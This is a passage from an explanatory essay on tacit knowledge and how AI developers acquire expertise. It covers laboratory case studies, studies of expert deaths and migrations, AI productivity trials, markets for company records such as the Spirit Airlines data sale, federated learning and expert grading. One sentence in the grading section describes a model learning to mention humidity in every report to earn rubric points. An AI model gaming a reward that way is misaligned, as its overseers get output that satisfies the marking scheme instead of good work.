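Collins admitted he had probably picked a field unusually well suited to his argument. It depended on apparatus and was so new that scientists had not learned its techniques as students. He also could not rule out that somebody might build the laser from publications alone or reinvent it without them. A French laboratory and the British defence laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Later publications improved, and one gave scale drawings, machining instructions and the manufacturers' part numbers, though an American laboratory planning to follow it still telephoned first to check the measurements.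 Collins later classed much of what the laser builders lacked as relational knowledge, meaning knowledge that could be written down but had not been, which suggests that better papers would have removed much of the delay.

### Measuring the quality of sapphire

Collins found a longer delay in research on gravitational waves. Detectors for these waves need mirrors made from a material with a high quality factor, or Q, meaning that vibrations in it die away slowly. For about twenty years a group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million, though groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried.

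To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field and uses a laser to track the vibration as it fades. Friction in the thread or its clamp drains energy and makes the crystal look worse than it is. Mistakes therefore tend to give low readings, and a laboratory that gets one can't easily tell whether the crystal or its own technique is the cause.

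In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire, and the group tried twenty different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after a further week the group measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

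Checkhov's method differed from the Glasgow group's in several small ways. The Glasgow group pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurement, so he could fit in more attempts. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, made of fine Chinese silk instead of steel piano wire. Collins calls this kind of gap mismatched salience, because each side attends to different details and neither knows what to ask or tell the other.

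The thread also needed grease. The Moscow group had published this, and its book recommended pork fat, but there are no words for exactly how much to apply. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Scots copied him and discovered that only some people had suitable skin, so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease they had used. Collins calls knowledge that has to be shown or pointed out ostensive knowledge. He also describes knowledge that neither party recognises, as when a visitor picks up an important habit without either of them noticing. A camera might record such a habit, since nobody has to know in advance that it matters, but a viewer would still have to work out which of the many habits on film made the difference.

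A few days in Moscow also convinced the Glasgow group that the Russian results were sound, and that belief kept them trying through months of failure. They learned to distrust a reading that stayed the same all morning, because Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. Collins suggested that papers should report this kind of difficulty, for example by saying that a first success took 17 months and about 165 runs. That would take one sentence and would help any person or machine deciding whether to make a twentieth attempt.

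Tacit knowledge accounts for only part of the twenty years. Cold War politics limited contact, and Western scientists suspected that the Russians had special crystals. In July 1999, an Australian group reported that it had repeated the result independently, using tungsten wire. Success was therefore possible without personal contact, though it took the Australians many years too.

### Can a technology be forgotten?

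A society could lose a skill that exists only in its practitioners if it stopped training new ones. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons this way. The physics would remain in textbooks, but if design stopped and the last designers died without successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

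Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, rely partly on the history of how nuclear weapons spread. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet physicists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although several of its scientists had worked on the American project.

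These delays are weak evidence about tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build an entire industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Britain's experience also fits the argument poorly, because Britain had some of the people as well as the explicit knowledge. One explanation is that each person had learned only a small part of what several thousand people knew between them.

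More direct support comes from interviews with American weapons designers, who told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even the most elaborate computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgement, and that only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer. Dennis also describes a second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952, whose first two tests failed even though its staff had access to everything the first laboratory had written down. But its designers had deliberately tried unfamiliar approaches, which may be why the tests failed.

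MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their argument has limits, and that a country willing to take short cuts might produce a crude weapon fairly quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop a programme, but would make early failures more common, raise costs and add time. Anyone starting again would also know that such a weapon can be built, which the first inventors did not. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) lists lost skill as one factor contributing to irreversibility, alongside the dismantling of materials and institutions and changes in what the weapons mean to people.

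Dennis also notes that a skill can become unnecessary. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine, and a laboratory now needs only someone who can operate it. They codified the procedure without anyone having to put the technician's skill into words. This is most likely where many laboratories want the same procedure, since a manufacturer has little reason to design a machine for a single customer.

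### When an expert dies

Case studies describe how know-how spreads, but they cannot show how much research suffers when it doesn't. To estimate that, economists again use natural experiments in which an expert leaves or arrives.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. They followed 5,267 of the scientists' co-authors at medical schools and matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose eminent co-author had not died. They measured output by counting papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals. After the death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. The fall became statistically clear after three or four years, and there was no sign of recovery. The scientists who died had an average of 47 co-authors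 each, so an 8% loss from every co-author adds up to the work of nearly four people, in addition to the dead scientist's own.

Some of this fall came from losing the star's work on joint papers. Azoulay and colleagues therefore excluded every paper written with the star, and still found a fall of about 5%. The star's closest and most recent collaborators did not lose significantly more than other co-authors, which is evidence against the explanation that teams struggled to replace the star's special skills. On average, a co-author had last published with the star nine years before the death.

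The star might instead have helped people get money or make contacts, so Azoulay and colleagues tested for both. Co-authors did no worse after losing a star who had sat on government grant panels, or had close ties to panel members, than after losing another star. The size of the star's own grants also made little difference. Co-authors did not lose significantly more if the star had linked many otherwise separate researchers, and the star's former trainees did no worse than other co-authors.

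Output seemed to fall more among co-authors whose research was closer to the star's. It fell by about 17% for the quarter with the most overlap and by about 6.5% for the rest, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Losses also appeared larger when the star's work had been heavily cited. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, but called their case circumstantial because they could not test whether stars had influenced journal editors.

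Their result is also about more than tacit knowledge. The star's papers were still available, but the star's sudden death took away both unpublished know-how and the advice and ideas the star would have produced in later years. A recording made the day before could have saved only the know-how.

A later study by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at researchers who had not worked with the star. According to the abstract in Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015), collaborators published much less in the star's fields after the death, but non-collaborators published 8% more. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and often came from scientists who had not been active in the field before. Eminent scientists thus seem to help their collaborators while discouraging outsiders, so the fall in collaborators' output is a poor guide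 to what science as a whole lost.

### When an expert moves

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists, and many of them fled. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) examines how American chemistry changed when some of them arrived, comparing patents by US inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Americans could read the publications of both groups, but only the émigrés had come to live among them. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, and NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014) reports that it remained high into the 1950s.

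The émigrés might have chosen fields where American invention was about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore predicted each field's exposure from what the dismissed chemists had worked on before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, a summary of the research, reports a resulting increase of 71%, or 170 extra patents a year in each field, compared with an average of 241 in the fields of the other German chemists. This estimate may be higher than the simple comparison's 31% because antisemitism in the United States kept émigrés out of the most promising fields, which would make the simple comparison too low. The gap between the two estimates also shows how uncertain the size of the effect is.

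The émigrés' own work cannot account for an increase this large. Moser and colleagues found that it came from inventors who were new to the fields, while those already working there did not become noticeably more productive. This fits the idea that the émigrés taught newcomers what they could not have learned from German journals. But a famous professor can also attract students and money to a subject, and the patent counts do not separate that effect from teaching.

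Most experts who move simply change jobs, and employers often try to prevent this with non-compete agreements, which bar staff from joining or founding a rival for a set time. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei compared American states that changed how readily their courts enforced these agreements. They estimated that an average-sized move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19% over the next ten years.

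After a change in the law, the same people remain, with the same training, and the main difference is where they may work. Lost labour is therefore a less likely explanation than it is for sudden deaths. But a worker who can leave may also find a job that suits her better or start a company, and either could produce more patents even if her new colleagues learned nothing from her. The 16 to 19% is therefore an estimate of the total reduction in patents from restricting mobility, and slower learning accounts for only part of it.

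### Novices and programmers with AI help

An AI system that has read the literature could act as the experienced colleague a novice lacks. Active Site, a research organisation, tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to spend eight weeks on biology tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

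Programming needs little bodily skill, but it can depend heavily on relational knowledge. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomised trial that the research organisation METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

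METR named undocumented context as one of several likely causes. Programmers who have spent years on a project know which parts break easily, why an odd piece of code has to stay and what the other maintainers will accept. The AI tools had the code but not this background, so they sometimes proposed changes that an insider would have rejected. The programmers' familiarity with the projects also left less for a tool to add. But METR did not vary how well the projects were documented, so the trial cannot show how much of the 19% was due to missing context and how much to the unreliability of the models at the time.

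The slowdown did not recur in a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 and reported on in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time when they could use AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks they expected it to help with most, so those tasks never entered the comparison.

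The tools had improved in the meantime, but the projects had not become well documented. An AI agent can work out some of what an experienced maintainer knows from the code, its tests and the record of past changes. It can also try a change and see what breaks, which the chip engineers cannot do as cheaply with a production line. Knowing what other maintainers will accept is closer to what Collins calls collective knowledge, but open-source projects leave a public record of years of argument about earlier proposals. Most companies keep the equivalent arguments private, and many of those arguments take place in conversations that nobody records.

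## Getting data out of companies

Companies record much of their work in machine logs, support tickets, emails and chat messages. To train an AI system on these records, a developer first needs permission to use them. Someone then has to digitize paper records, clean the data, convert records from different systems to a standard format and store the result where a training program can read it. Even a willing company may take months to produce anything useful.

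### From the factory floor to the training set

Factories often have no single database that they could copy for an outsider. Each machine in a chip factory may store its own logs, and the team that runs one machine may be unable to see the logs of the next. Work orders, inspection reports and laboratory notebooks may exist only on paper. One large aerospace manufacturer reportedly kept its aircraft quality tests as scans of handwritten forms, so nobody could search them for a fault that was becoming more common. Factories also collect far more data than they use. Engineers usually track a few measurements they know are important and may delete the rest.

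Permission to use a company's data can be harder to get than a contract with the company. People who install data systems for manufacturers say that a company may agree to buy software for millions of dollars and then withhold the data the software needs. Chipmakers worry about industrial espionage, and some keep their factory computers off the internet altogether. One company required would-be suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room for its data before it had agreed to buy anything. In a large company, several departments may have their own security rules, which sometimes conflict. Employees can also have personal reasons to obstruct the work. An engineer may fear that the new system will replace her or make her department look bad, or she may have no time to help.

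The software company Palantir got data by sending staff to its customers' sites, a job done by at least a third of its employees in 2016 and 2017. They installed the software, made themselves useful to front-line workers and negotiated for data. Palantir looked for customers in serious trouble, because their executives had a reason to overrule managers who refused to share data. The method worked, but each new customer needed another team.

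Cleaning the data also takes more judgement than it seems to. Suppose two columns in the chip factory's logs contain identical pressure readings. One may be a duplicate that an analyst can safely delete, or the readings may come from two sensors that agreed only because a valve was shut that week. The analyst can't tell which is true from the data and has to ask somebody who knows the machine, so cleaning the records takes some of the unwritten knowledge they lack.

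The labour of negotiating for data and cleaning it grows roughly in proportion to the number of sources. Suppose a factory has 200 machines, and each one takes three days of negotiation and five days of data cleaning. The total is 1,600 working days, or about seven years for one person. Copying finished software to the last machine takes almost no work, but that machine may still have its own data format and history, and a different manager to persuade to share the data.

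AI has made digitizing much cheaper. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released olmOCR, which could convert a million PDF pages to text for less than $200 in computing costs. AI also does much of the programming needed to clean data. In 2024 an experienced analyst could still find that correcting a chatbot's work took longer than writing the conversion script by hand. Agents that can finish a day's programming by themselves can write and test such a script with little supervision. They can also search ten years of readings for a moment when the two pressure columns differed, but if the columns never differed, the agent still has to ask an engineer.

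Agents have changed negotiation less than data cleaning. They can draft a contract or fill in a security questionnaire, but the manager who reads it has the same reasons to refuse as before. If agents cut the cleaning in the example from five days per machine to half a day, the total falls from 1,600 days of labour to 700, of which negotiation takes 600. Several people can negotiate at once, so the work may take much less calendar time. A determined chief executive can also order the whole factory to cooperate, but an outside AI developer can't.

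### The market for company records

A company that is closing down has fewer reasons to withhold its data, and in 2026 selling such companies' records became a business. SimpleClosure, which helps startups wind down, began selling their data in April through a platform called Asset Hub. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's investigation, reports more than 150 deals on the platform by October. One founder, Keelan Miskell, got about $25,000 for the code of his failed cryptocurrency startup and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its documents and messages.

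Most sales are about this size. heise online's *Lucrative internal data* gives a typical range of $10,000 to $100,000 for a company's chat archives, emails and source code. It also reports that one firm took in just over $1 million for almost 100 sets of data. That averages little more than $10,000 each, so most of those sales must have been near the bottom of the range.

The market is growing quickly. Protege, a company that helps others work out whether they can sell their data, had handled at least $100 million in deals in 2026 by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报. The buyers include Google, as well as Mercor and Surge AI, which supply AI developers with training material.

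Some offers go to companies still in business. In June, Google invited the makers of popular Android apps to sell it copies of their code, including code from abandoned projects. The sellers would keep their rights and could also sell the code to others. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) notes that the invitation did not mention AI, though a page it linked to did. Nobody outside the pilot knows how much Google offered to pay.

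Buyers are especially interested in messages and tickets, which show how people got to a result. A finished report contains the conclusion but seldom the approaches that failed or the question that changed somebody's mind. The 科创板日报 article gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss possible causes in a chat channel, an email contains the solution, and the code history shows what they changed. None of these records is worth much alone, but together they show an AI agent how to get from a vague complaint to a repair.

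Developers can also use such a chain to build a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated task with automatic scoring in which an AI agent learns by trial and error. They can recreate the company's systems as they were when the ticket arrived, let the agent look for the fault and check whether its repair works. The original engineers' solution shows that the task is possible and gives developers a reference for scoring. The agent does not have to imitate the engineers and may find a better repair.

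Surge AI buys company records for AI training. Nick Heiner, who leads the work there, told MIT Technology Review that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined, if the conversations are varied and detailed. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* describes the product Roots, a mock holding company in which agents practise financial services and manage complicated calendars. Anthropic has reportedly considered spending $1 billion on simulated workplaces, according to Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*.

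The public still doesn't know how much these records improve an AI system. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* notes that no company has released a test comparing training on real company data with the alternatives. A developer could run such a test by training one copy of a model on bought records and another on an equal amount of AI-generated data or demonstrations by paid experts, then giving both copies tasks from a company whose records neither had seen. AI developers may well have done this in private. Until one publishes the results, the main evidence that the records are useful is that developers keep buying them, though at $25,000 a company they can afford to buy without knowing whether the records help.

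The data on the market is also a skewed sample of what companies know. Failed startups mostly leave behind records of programming, sales and office administration, which resemble those of thousands of other companies. These records are good for teaching an agent to do office work, but they contain very little about making chips or drugs, because the companies that are good at making those are still in business.

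### The Spirit Airlines sale

The largest known sale of company data so far came from Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier with decades of physical operations. It cancelled all its flights on 2 May 2026 and began to sell what it owned. The auction of its business data opened at $5 million. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reported that Google won in August with a bid of $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million. A rival bidder then offered $12.5 million, but the court went on to consider Google's purchase.

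TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines* lists what the package contained, according to court documents from the time. It included about 100 million emails, 500 million items from Microsoft Teams, 30 million lines of code, and records of flight movements, maintenance and fares. It also included 175,658 employee records going back to 1986, more than a million time cards, 3.4 million payroll records and 5 million crew pairings (the sequences of flights assigned to a crew). The airline left out 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty programme records.

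According to SmarterArticles, a court filing in November gave much higher counts of about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items and 91 million stored files. If those figures are right, Google paid less than half a cent per message, even if the whole price was for the messages.

Google said it would receive no personal information, because a third party would first de-identify the data by removing whatever linked them to particular people. The sale agreement gave Google a good deal of control over this process. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) found that Google could choose the firm that did the work, would pay for it, and could review and comment on the process. The firm had to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person or event stay linked after the names are removed.

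Links between records make company data useful for training AI, but they also make it easier to identify people. Suppose a mechanic called Maria Lopez reports a faulty pump on an aircraft one night, discusses it with a supervisor and orders a part. If the firm deletes her name everywhere, nobody can tell that the three records belong together, and the lesson about how to repair a pump is lost. If it replaces her name with "Employee 4417" each time, an AI system can follow the whole job. But anyone who knows which mechanic worked on that aircraft that night can work out who Employee 4417 is and then read everything else she wrote.

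The Association of Flight Attendants, the union for Spirit's cabin crew, found the planned sale in the bankruptcy papers and objected. It argued that the agreement protected customers, though Google was getting little customer data, and barely covered employees, whose data made up much of the package. *'Adding insult to injury'* (Hong, 2026) quotes the union's complaint that employee data was "far more confidential than the customer data, yet receives far less protection". The union's president, Sara Nelson, added that Spirit still owed flight attendants their accrued holiday and sick pay. The union wanted Spirit to remove anything that could identify its members, but did not ask the court to stop the sale.

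The court put off its decision, and others joined the dispute. EPIC, a privacy group, filed a brief supporting the union. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) set out EPIC's case in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly* and pointed out that the agreement's privacy terms referred only to consumers. A group of 121 members of Congress also criticised the sale. In October a consumer privacy ombudsman told the court that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect customers (Law360, *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*). That finding did not address the union's complaint, which was about the treatment of employees.

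Google agreed to new terms on 9 November. It would not receive employees' medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records or identity documents, and it promised not to try to identify anyone. An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, would review the de-identified data. The union withdrew its objection, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy company and still fears that somebody will connect the records whenever such data are copied, licensed or stolen.

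The new terms made the data somewhat less useful, because an agent learning to run an airline would benefit from disciplinary and safety records, which describe what went wrong and who should have noticed. The process is still meant to preserve the links between the remaining records, and Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* suggests that Google could use them to train tools that reconstruct how a team handled a task across several systems.

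The flight attendants won these terms partly because a bankruptcy sale is public and needs a judge's approval. When a small startup sells its chat archive privately, its former employees may never hear about it. Law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that no federal law bans such sales, but that employers should get workers' express consent. The money usually goes to creditors and investors, so the people who wrote the messages have little to gain.

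### Why healthy companies refuse

Jones and Tonetti argued that firms hoard data because they fear losing the business to a rival. That fear also explains why the market began with companies that had closed. A closed company has no business to lose, so it gains from any price above the cost of preparing the data. For a healthy company worth $10 billion, adding even a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of losing the business means an expected loss of $10 million, as much as Google paid for all of Spirit's records.

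Eight days after the startup Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot would buy it, the data company Mercor offered Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code history, project plans, files and meeting transcripts. Other data companies also approached Warmly, and its chief executive turned them all down. Mercor's offer was many times what a failed startup could expect, but Warmly's business was going to continue under HubSpot, which might not have wanted Warmly's sales methods in a model that anyone could use.

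Rivals can benefit from a company's records without seeing them. If an AI developer trains a model on one chipmaker's repair logs and then sells the model to the whole industry, every competitor gets some of the benefit of what that chipmaker learned. *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business* (Frawley, 2026) warns companies that their data may soon improve their competitors' tools. How serious this is depends on the data. Competitors gain very little from a model that has learned how one company handles a late invoice, but a model that has learned why wafers fail in August could eliminate a lead that took years to build.

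Many of a company's records are also about other people. Its emails contain customers' complaints, suppliers' prices and employees' illnesses, and it may have signed contracts promising to keep some of this secret. Privacy law limits what a hospital can do with its patients' records. De-identification removes names, but a supplier's confidential design is still confidential without the supplier's name on it. The lawyer Greg Ewing called such data "legally radioactive". If a company has a hundred large customers, selling its data for $50,000 would hardly justify asking each of them for permission, let alone risking a lawsuit.

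Companies also worry that the AI developer will become a competitor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned businesses in July 2026 that AI labs were taking their know-how (Nolan 2026). Microsoft sells AI services to the same businesses, so the warning was partly a sales pitch, but the concern is reasonable. A developer that has learned from an insurer's files how to judge claims could offer insurance, or could charge the insurer more once the insurer depended on the model. TechRadar points out that Google, already a leading flight search service, was buying one airline's private history of fares and bookings.

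A company with these fears can still use AI on its records. It can let a supplier's agent read its files while the agent works, under a contract that forbids training on them, or run an open model on its own computers. Either way, the company gets most of the benefit for itself. But what the agent learns about the August failures stays inside that company, and another chipmaker's agent has to work it out again. It is less clear whether owners would keep refusing to allow training on their records if the AI on offer were far more capable, since they would also give up more by refusing.

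### Training a model without pooling the data

Federated learning is a way for several companies to train a shared model without showing each other their data. Every company keeps its records on its own computers, and only the model travels. A coordinator starts by sending each company the same model, which consists of a long list of numbers called weights. Each company trains its copy on its own records for a while, which changes the weights, and sends the new weights back. The coordinator averages them, giving more influence to companies with more records:

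*w* = (*n*₁/*n*) × *w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × *w*₂ + … 

Here *w*₁ is the first company's new weight, *n*₁ is the number of its records and *n* is the total for all companies. The coordinator sends the average back to the companies, and they repeat the process until the model stops improving. Suppose one company has 3,000 records and its training moves a weight to 0.2, while a second company has 1,000 records and its training moves the same weight to 0.6. The shared weight becomes 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

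The weights can still reveal private data, since they depend on it. Researchers showed in 2019 that they could sometimes reconstruct the original training images from the updates a participant sent. One defence is to hide each company's contribution inside the total. In the example, each company's weighted contribution is 0.15. The two companies secretly agree on a random number, say 57. The first adds it and sends 57.15, and the second subtracts it and sends −56.85. The coordinator can't learn anything useful from either number alone, but they add up to the correct 0.3. With only two companies, each could still work out the other's contribution by subtracting its own from the total, so the method protects better when many take part.

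Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, tried federated learning on a large scale in a project called MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022 and cost about €18 million. They wanted to predict from a molecule's structure how it would behave in laboratory tests, for example whether it would block a certain protein or damage the heart. Together they had more than 2.6 billion measurements from over 40,000 tests on 21 million molecules, data that no drug company would have handed to its rivals.

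The companies divided the model into two parts. They jointly trained the lower part, which turned a molecule's structure into a general description. Each company had its own upper part, which used that description to predict the results of the company's own tests. The companies never shared their upper parts, because rivals could have inferred from even a list of a company's tests which diseases it was working on.

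All ten companies got better models overall than they could train alone, but the gains were modest. The partners reported improvements of up to 4% in sorting molecules into active and inactive ones. The models could also make confident predictions about an approximately 10% wider range of new molecules. They improved most at predicting safety problems and how the body absorbs and removes a drug. More data continued to improve the models, but by less and less.

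These results are weak evidence that withheld drug data matter little. Each partner was a large company with a huge collection of its own, so it had less to gain from the others' data than a small biotechnology company or a university would. The project also used only measurements of molecules, not chemists' reasons for making one molecule and abandoning another. But the results count against the idea that rival drug companies each hold data that would transform the others' predictions.

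The AI Structural Biology consortium is using the same approach to predict how a potential drug fits into a protein, which helps chemists decide what to make next. Public data are scarcer for this problem. Public databases contain more than 200,000 protein structures, but relatively few show a protein bound to the kind of molecule that could become a medicine. Drug companies determine many such structures and keep them private. By October 2025, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex had joined an effort to train OpenFold3, an openly available model, on several thousand of them. Software from Apheris trains the model on each company's structures without moving them. To judge the benefit, the members need to compare the jointly trained model with one trained only on public data, using proteins and molecules unlike any they contributed.

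Federated learning removes one reason companies refuse to share data, the fear of losing control of their records, but the partners still have to clean their data and agree on a common format, and they can't inspect each other's records for mistakes. This work is easier for drug companies, which describe molecules in much the same way and run many similar safety tests. It would be harder for two chipmakers whose machines, sensors and recipes all differ. They would also have less reason to try, because a chipmaker that helps a rival waste fewer wafers may lose customers to it, whereas better safety tests help every drug company avoid the same expensive failures.

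## Teaching AI what experts know

A company's records leave out whatever nobody wrote down, and a healthy company may refuse to sell them. AI developers can also learn directly from skilled people. A model can pick up a skill from many examples of what experts did and how it turned out, so the experts don't have to explain it.

Suppose a developer wants a model that advises operators in the chip factory. Each training example pairs a situation, such as an hour of pressure readings after a cleaning, with what an experienced engineer did next. The model assigns a probability to every action the engineer could have taken. If it gave only 5% to her actual choice, the training program adjusts the model's weights so that this choice becomes a little more likely. In a simple version of the method, the program looks for the weights that make this sum as large as possible:

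*c*₁ log *p*₁ + *c*₂ log *p*₂ + …

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gives to what the engineer did in the first example, and *c*₁ is how much that example counts. The developer might set *c* to three if the wafers later passed their tests and to one if they failed, so that the model leans towards decisions that worked. After enough examples, the model can respond sensibly to readings that nobody has seen before.

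In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) describe the result as knowledge that is "codifiable to machines but not humans". The factory can copy the model's weights, but an engineer can't learn the skill by reading them.

The method can't distinguish a useful habit from one that merely accompanies success. If the best engineer works nights, when the air is cooler, the model may attribute the effects of the cooler air to her decisions. More examples from the night shift won't correct the mistake. Somebody has to supply examples of her work during the day, or let the model try her methods and observe the results.

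### Four ways to get the examples

Records of ordinary work are usually the cheapest source, because people produce them anyway. They contain real problems in the proportions in which they occur, and often the outcomes too, such as whether a customer stopped complaining or a wafer passed. They omit anything people did away from an instrument or keyboard, and they rarely show why somebody chose one action over another. They also contain few examples of rare events. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list this "long tail" of unusual situations among the limits on codification, since models trained on historical data can fail in situations with few past cases.

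Developers can fill such gaps by paying experts to carry out chosen tasks and recording every step, sometimes asking them to explain their thinking as they work. A developer can order 200 examples of a fault that occurs once a year. But the expert is working on an invented case, usually at home, without the colleagues and equipment she relies on. Her explanation may also be wrong because, like the subjects in the shock experiment that Polanyi cited, she may be responding to signs she can't identify.

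People often find it easier to recognise good work than to describe how to do it, and expert grading uses this. The model attempts a task many times and experts judge the attempts. To make their judgement reusable, they write a marking scheme, called a rubric. A rubric for the factory might give one point for considering humidity and two for checking the sensor before stopping the line. Another model can then apply the rubric to thousands more attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

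Grading misses whatever the experts leave out of the rubric. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that someone who recognizes good work may be unable to write down what makes it good. A model that earns points for considering humidity may learn to mention humidity in every report. Experts can catch this by reading the reports, but one expert can't read the output of a hundred agents.

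A reinforcement learning environment tests the result of an AI agent's work instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Experts choose realistic tasks, supply the files an employee would start with and decide what counts as success. The agent then practises thousands of times. Unlike a model that only copies records, it learns from the consequences of its own actions, but only those the builders included. For example, if a simulated chip factory leaves out humidity, an agent practising there cannot learn that humid August air makes wafers fail. Environments are easiest to build for programming, where running the software shows whether a repair works, and hardest for tasks whose results take months to appear.

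Developers usually combine these methods. They can base tasks on company records, first train a model on demonstrations, and then improve it using rubrics or automatic tests.

### What developers pay for expertise

Mercor, one of the bidders for Spirit Airlines' records, makes most of its money by hiring lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to teach AI models and judge their answers. According to a financial document obtained by the news site The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

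About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts, which would be roughly $410 million in six months. At an illustrative average of $100 an hour, this would buy about four million hours, or half a year of full-time work from some 4,000 people. That is a small workforce compared with the professions whose skills it is supposed to pass on. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, so the average member earned only about $80 in those six months, and most probably did no work.

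Pay for training AI varies widely. According to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026), the advertised maximum was much lower for some other specialists than for these attorneys, and one radiologist reportedly earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

Mercor announced in November that it had raised another $750 million. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the company's revenue growth supports him so far. Some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks, and Mercor is preparing for that too. It bought Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*), which 茄子 describes as a designer of such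 environments. It will also spend some of the new money on simulated workplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $750 Million Series D Doubles Valuation to $20 Billion* (2026).

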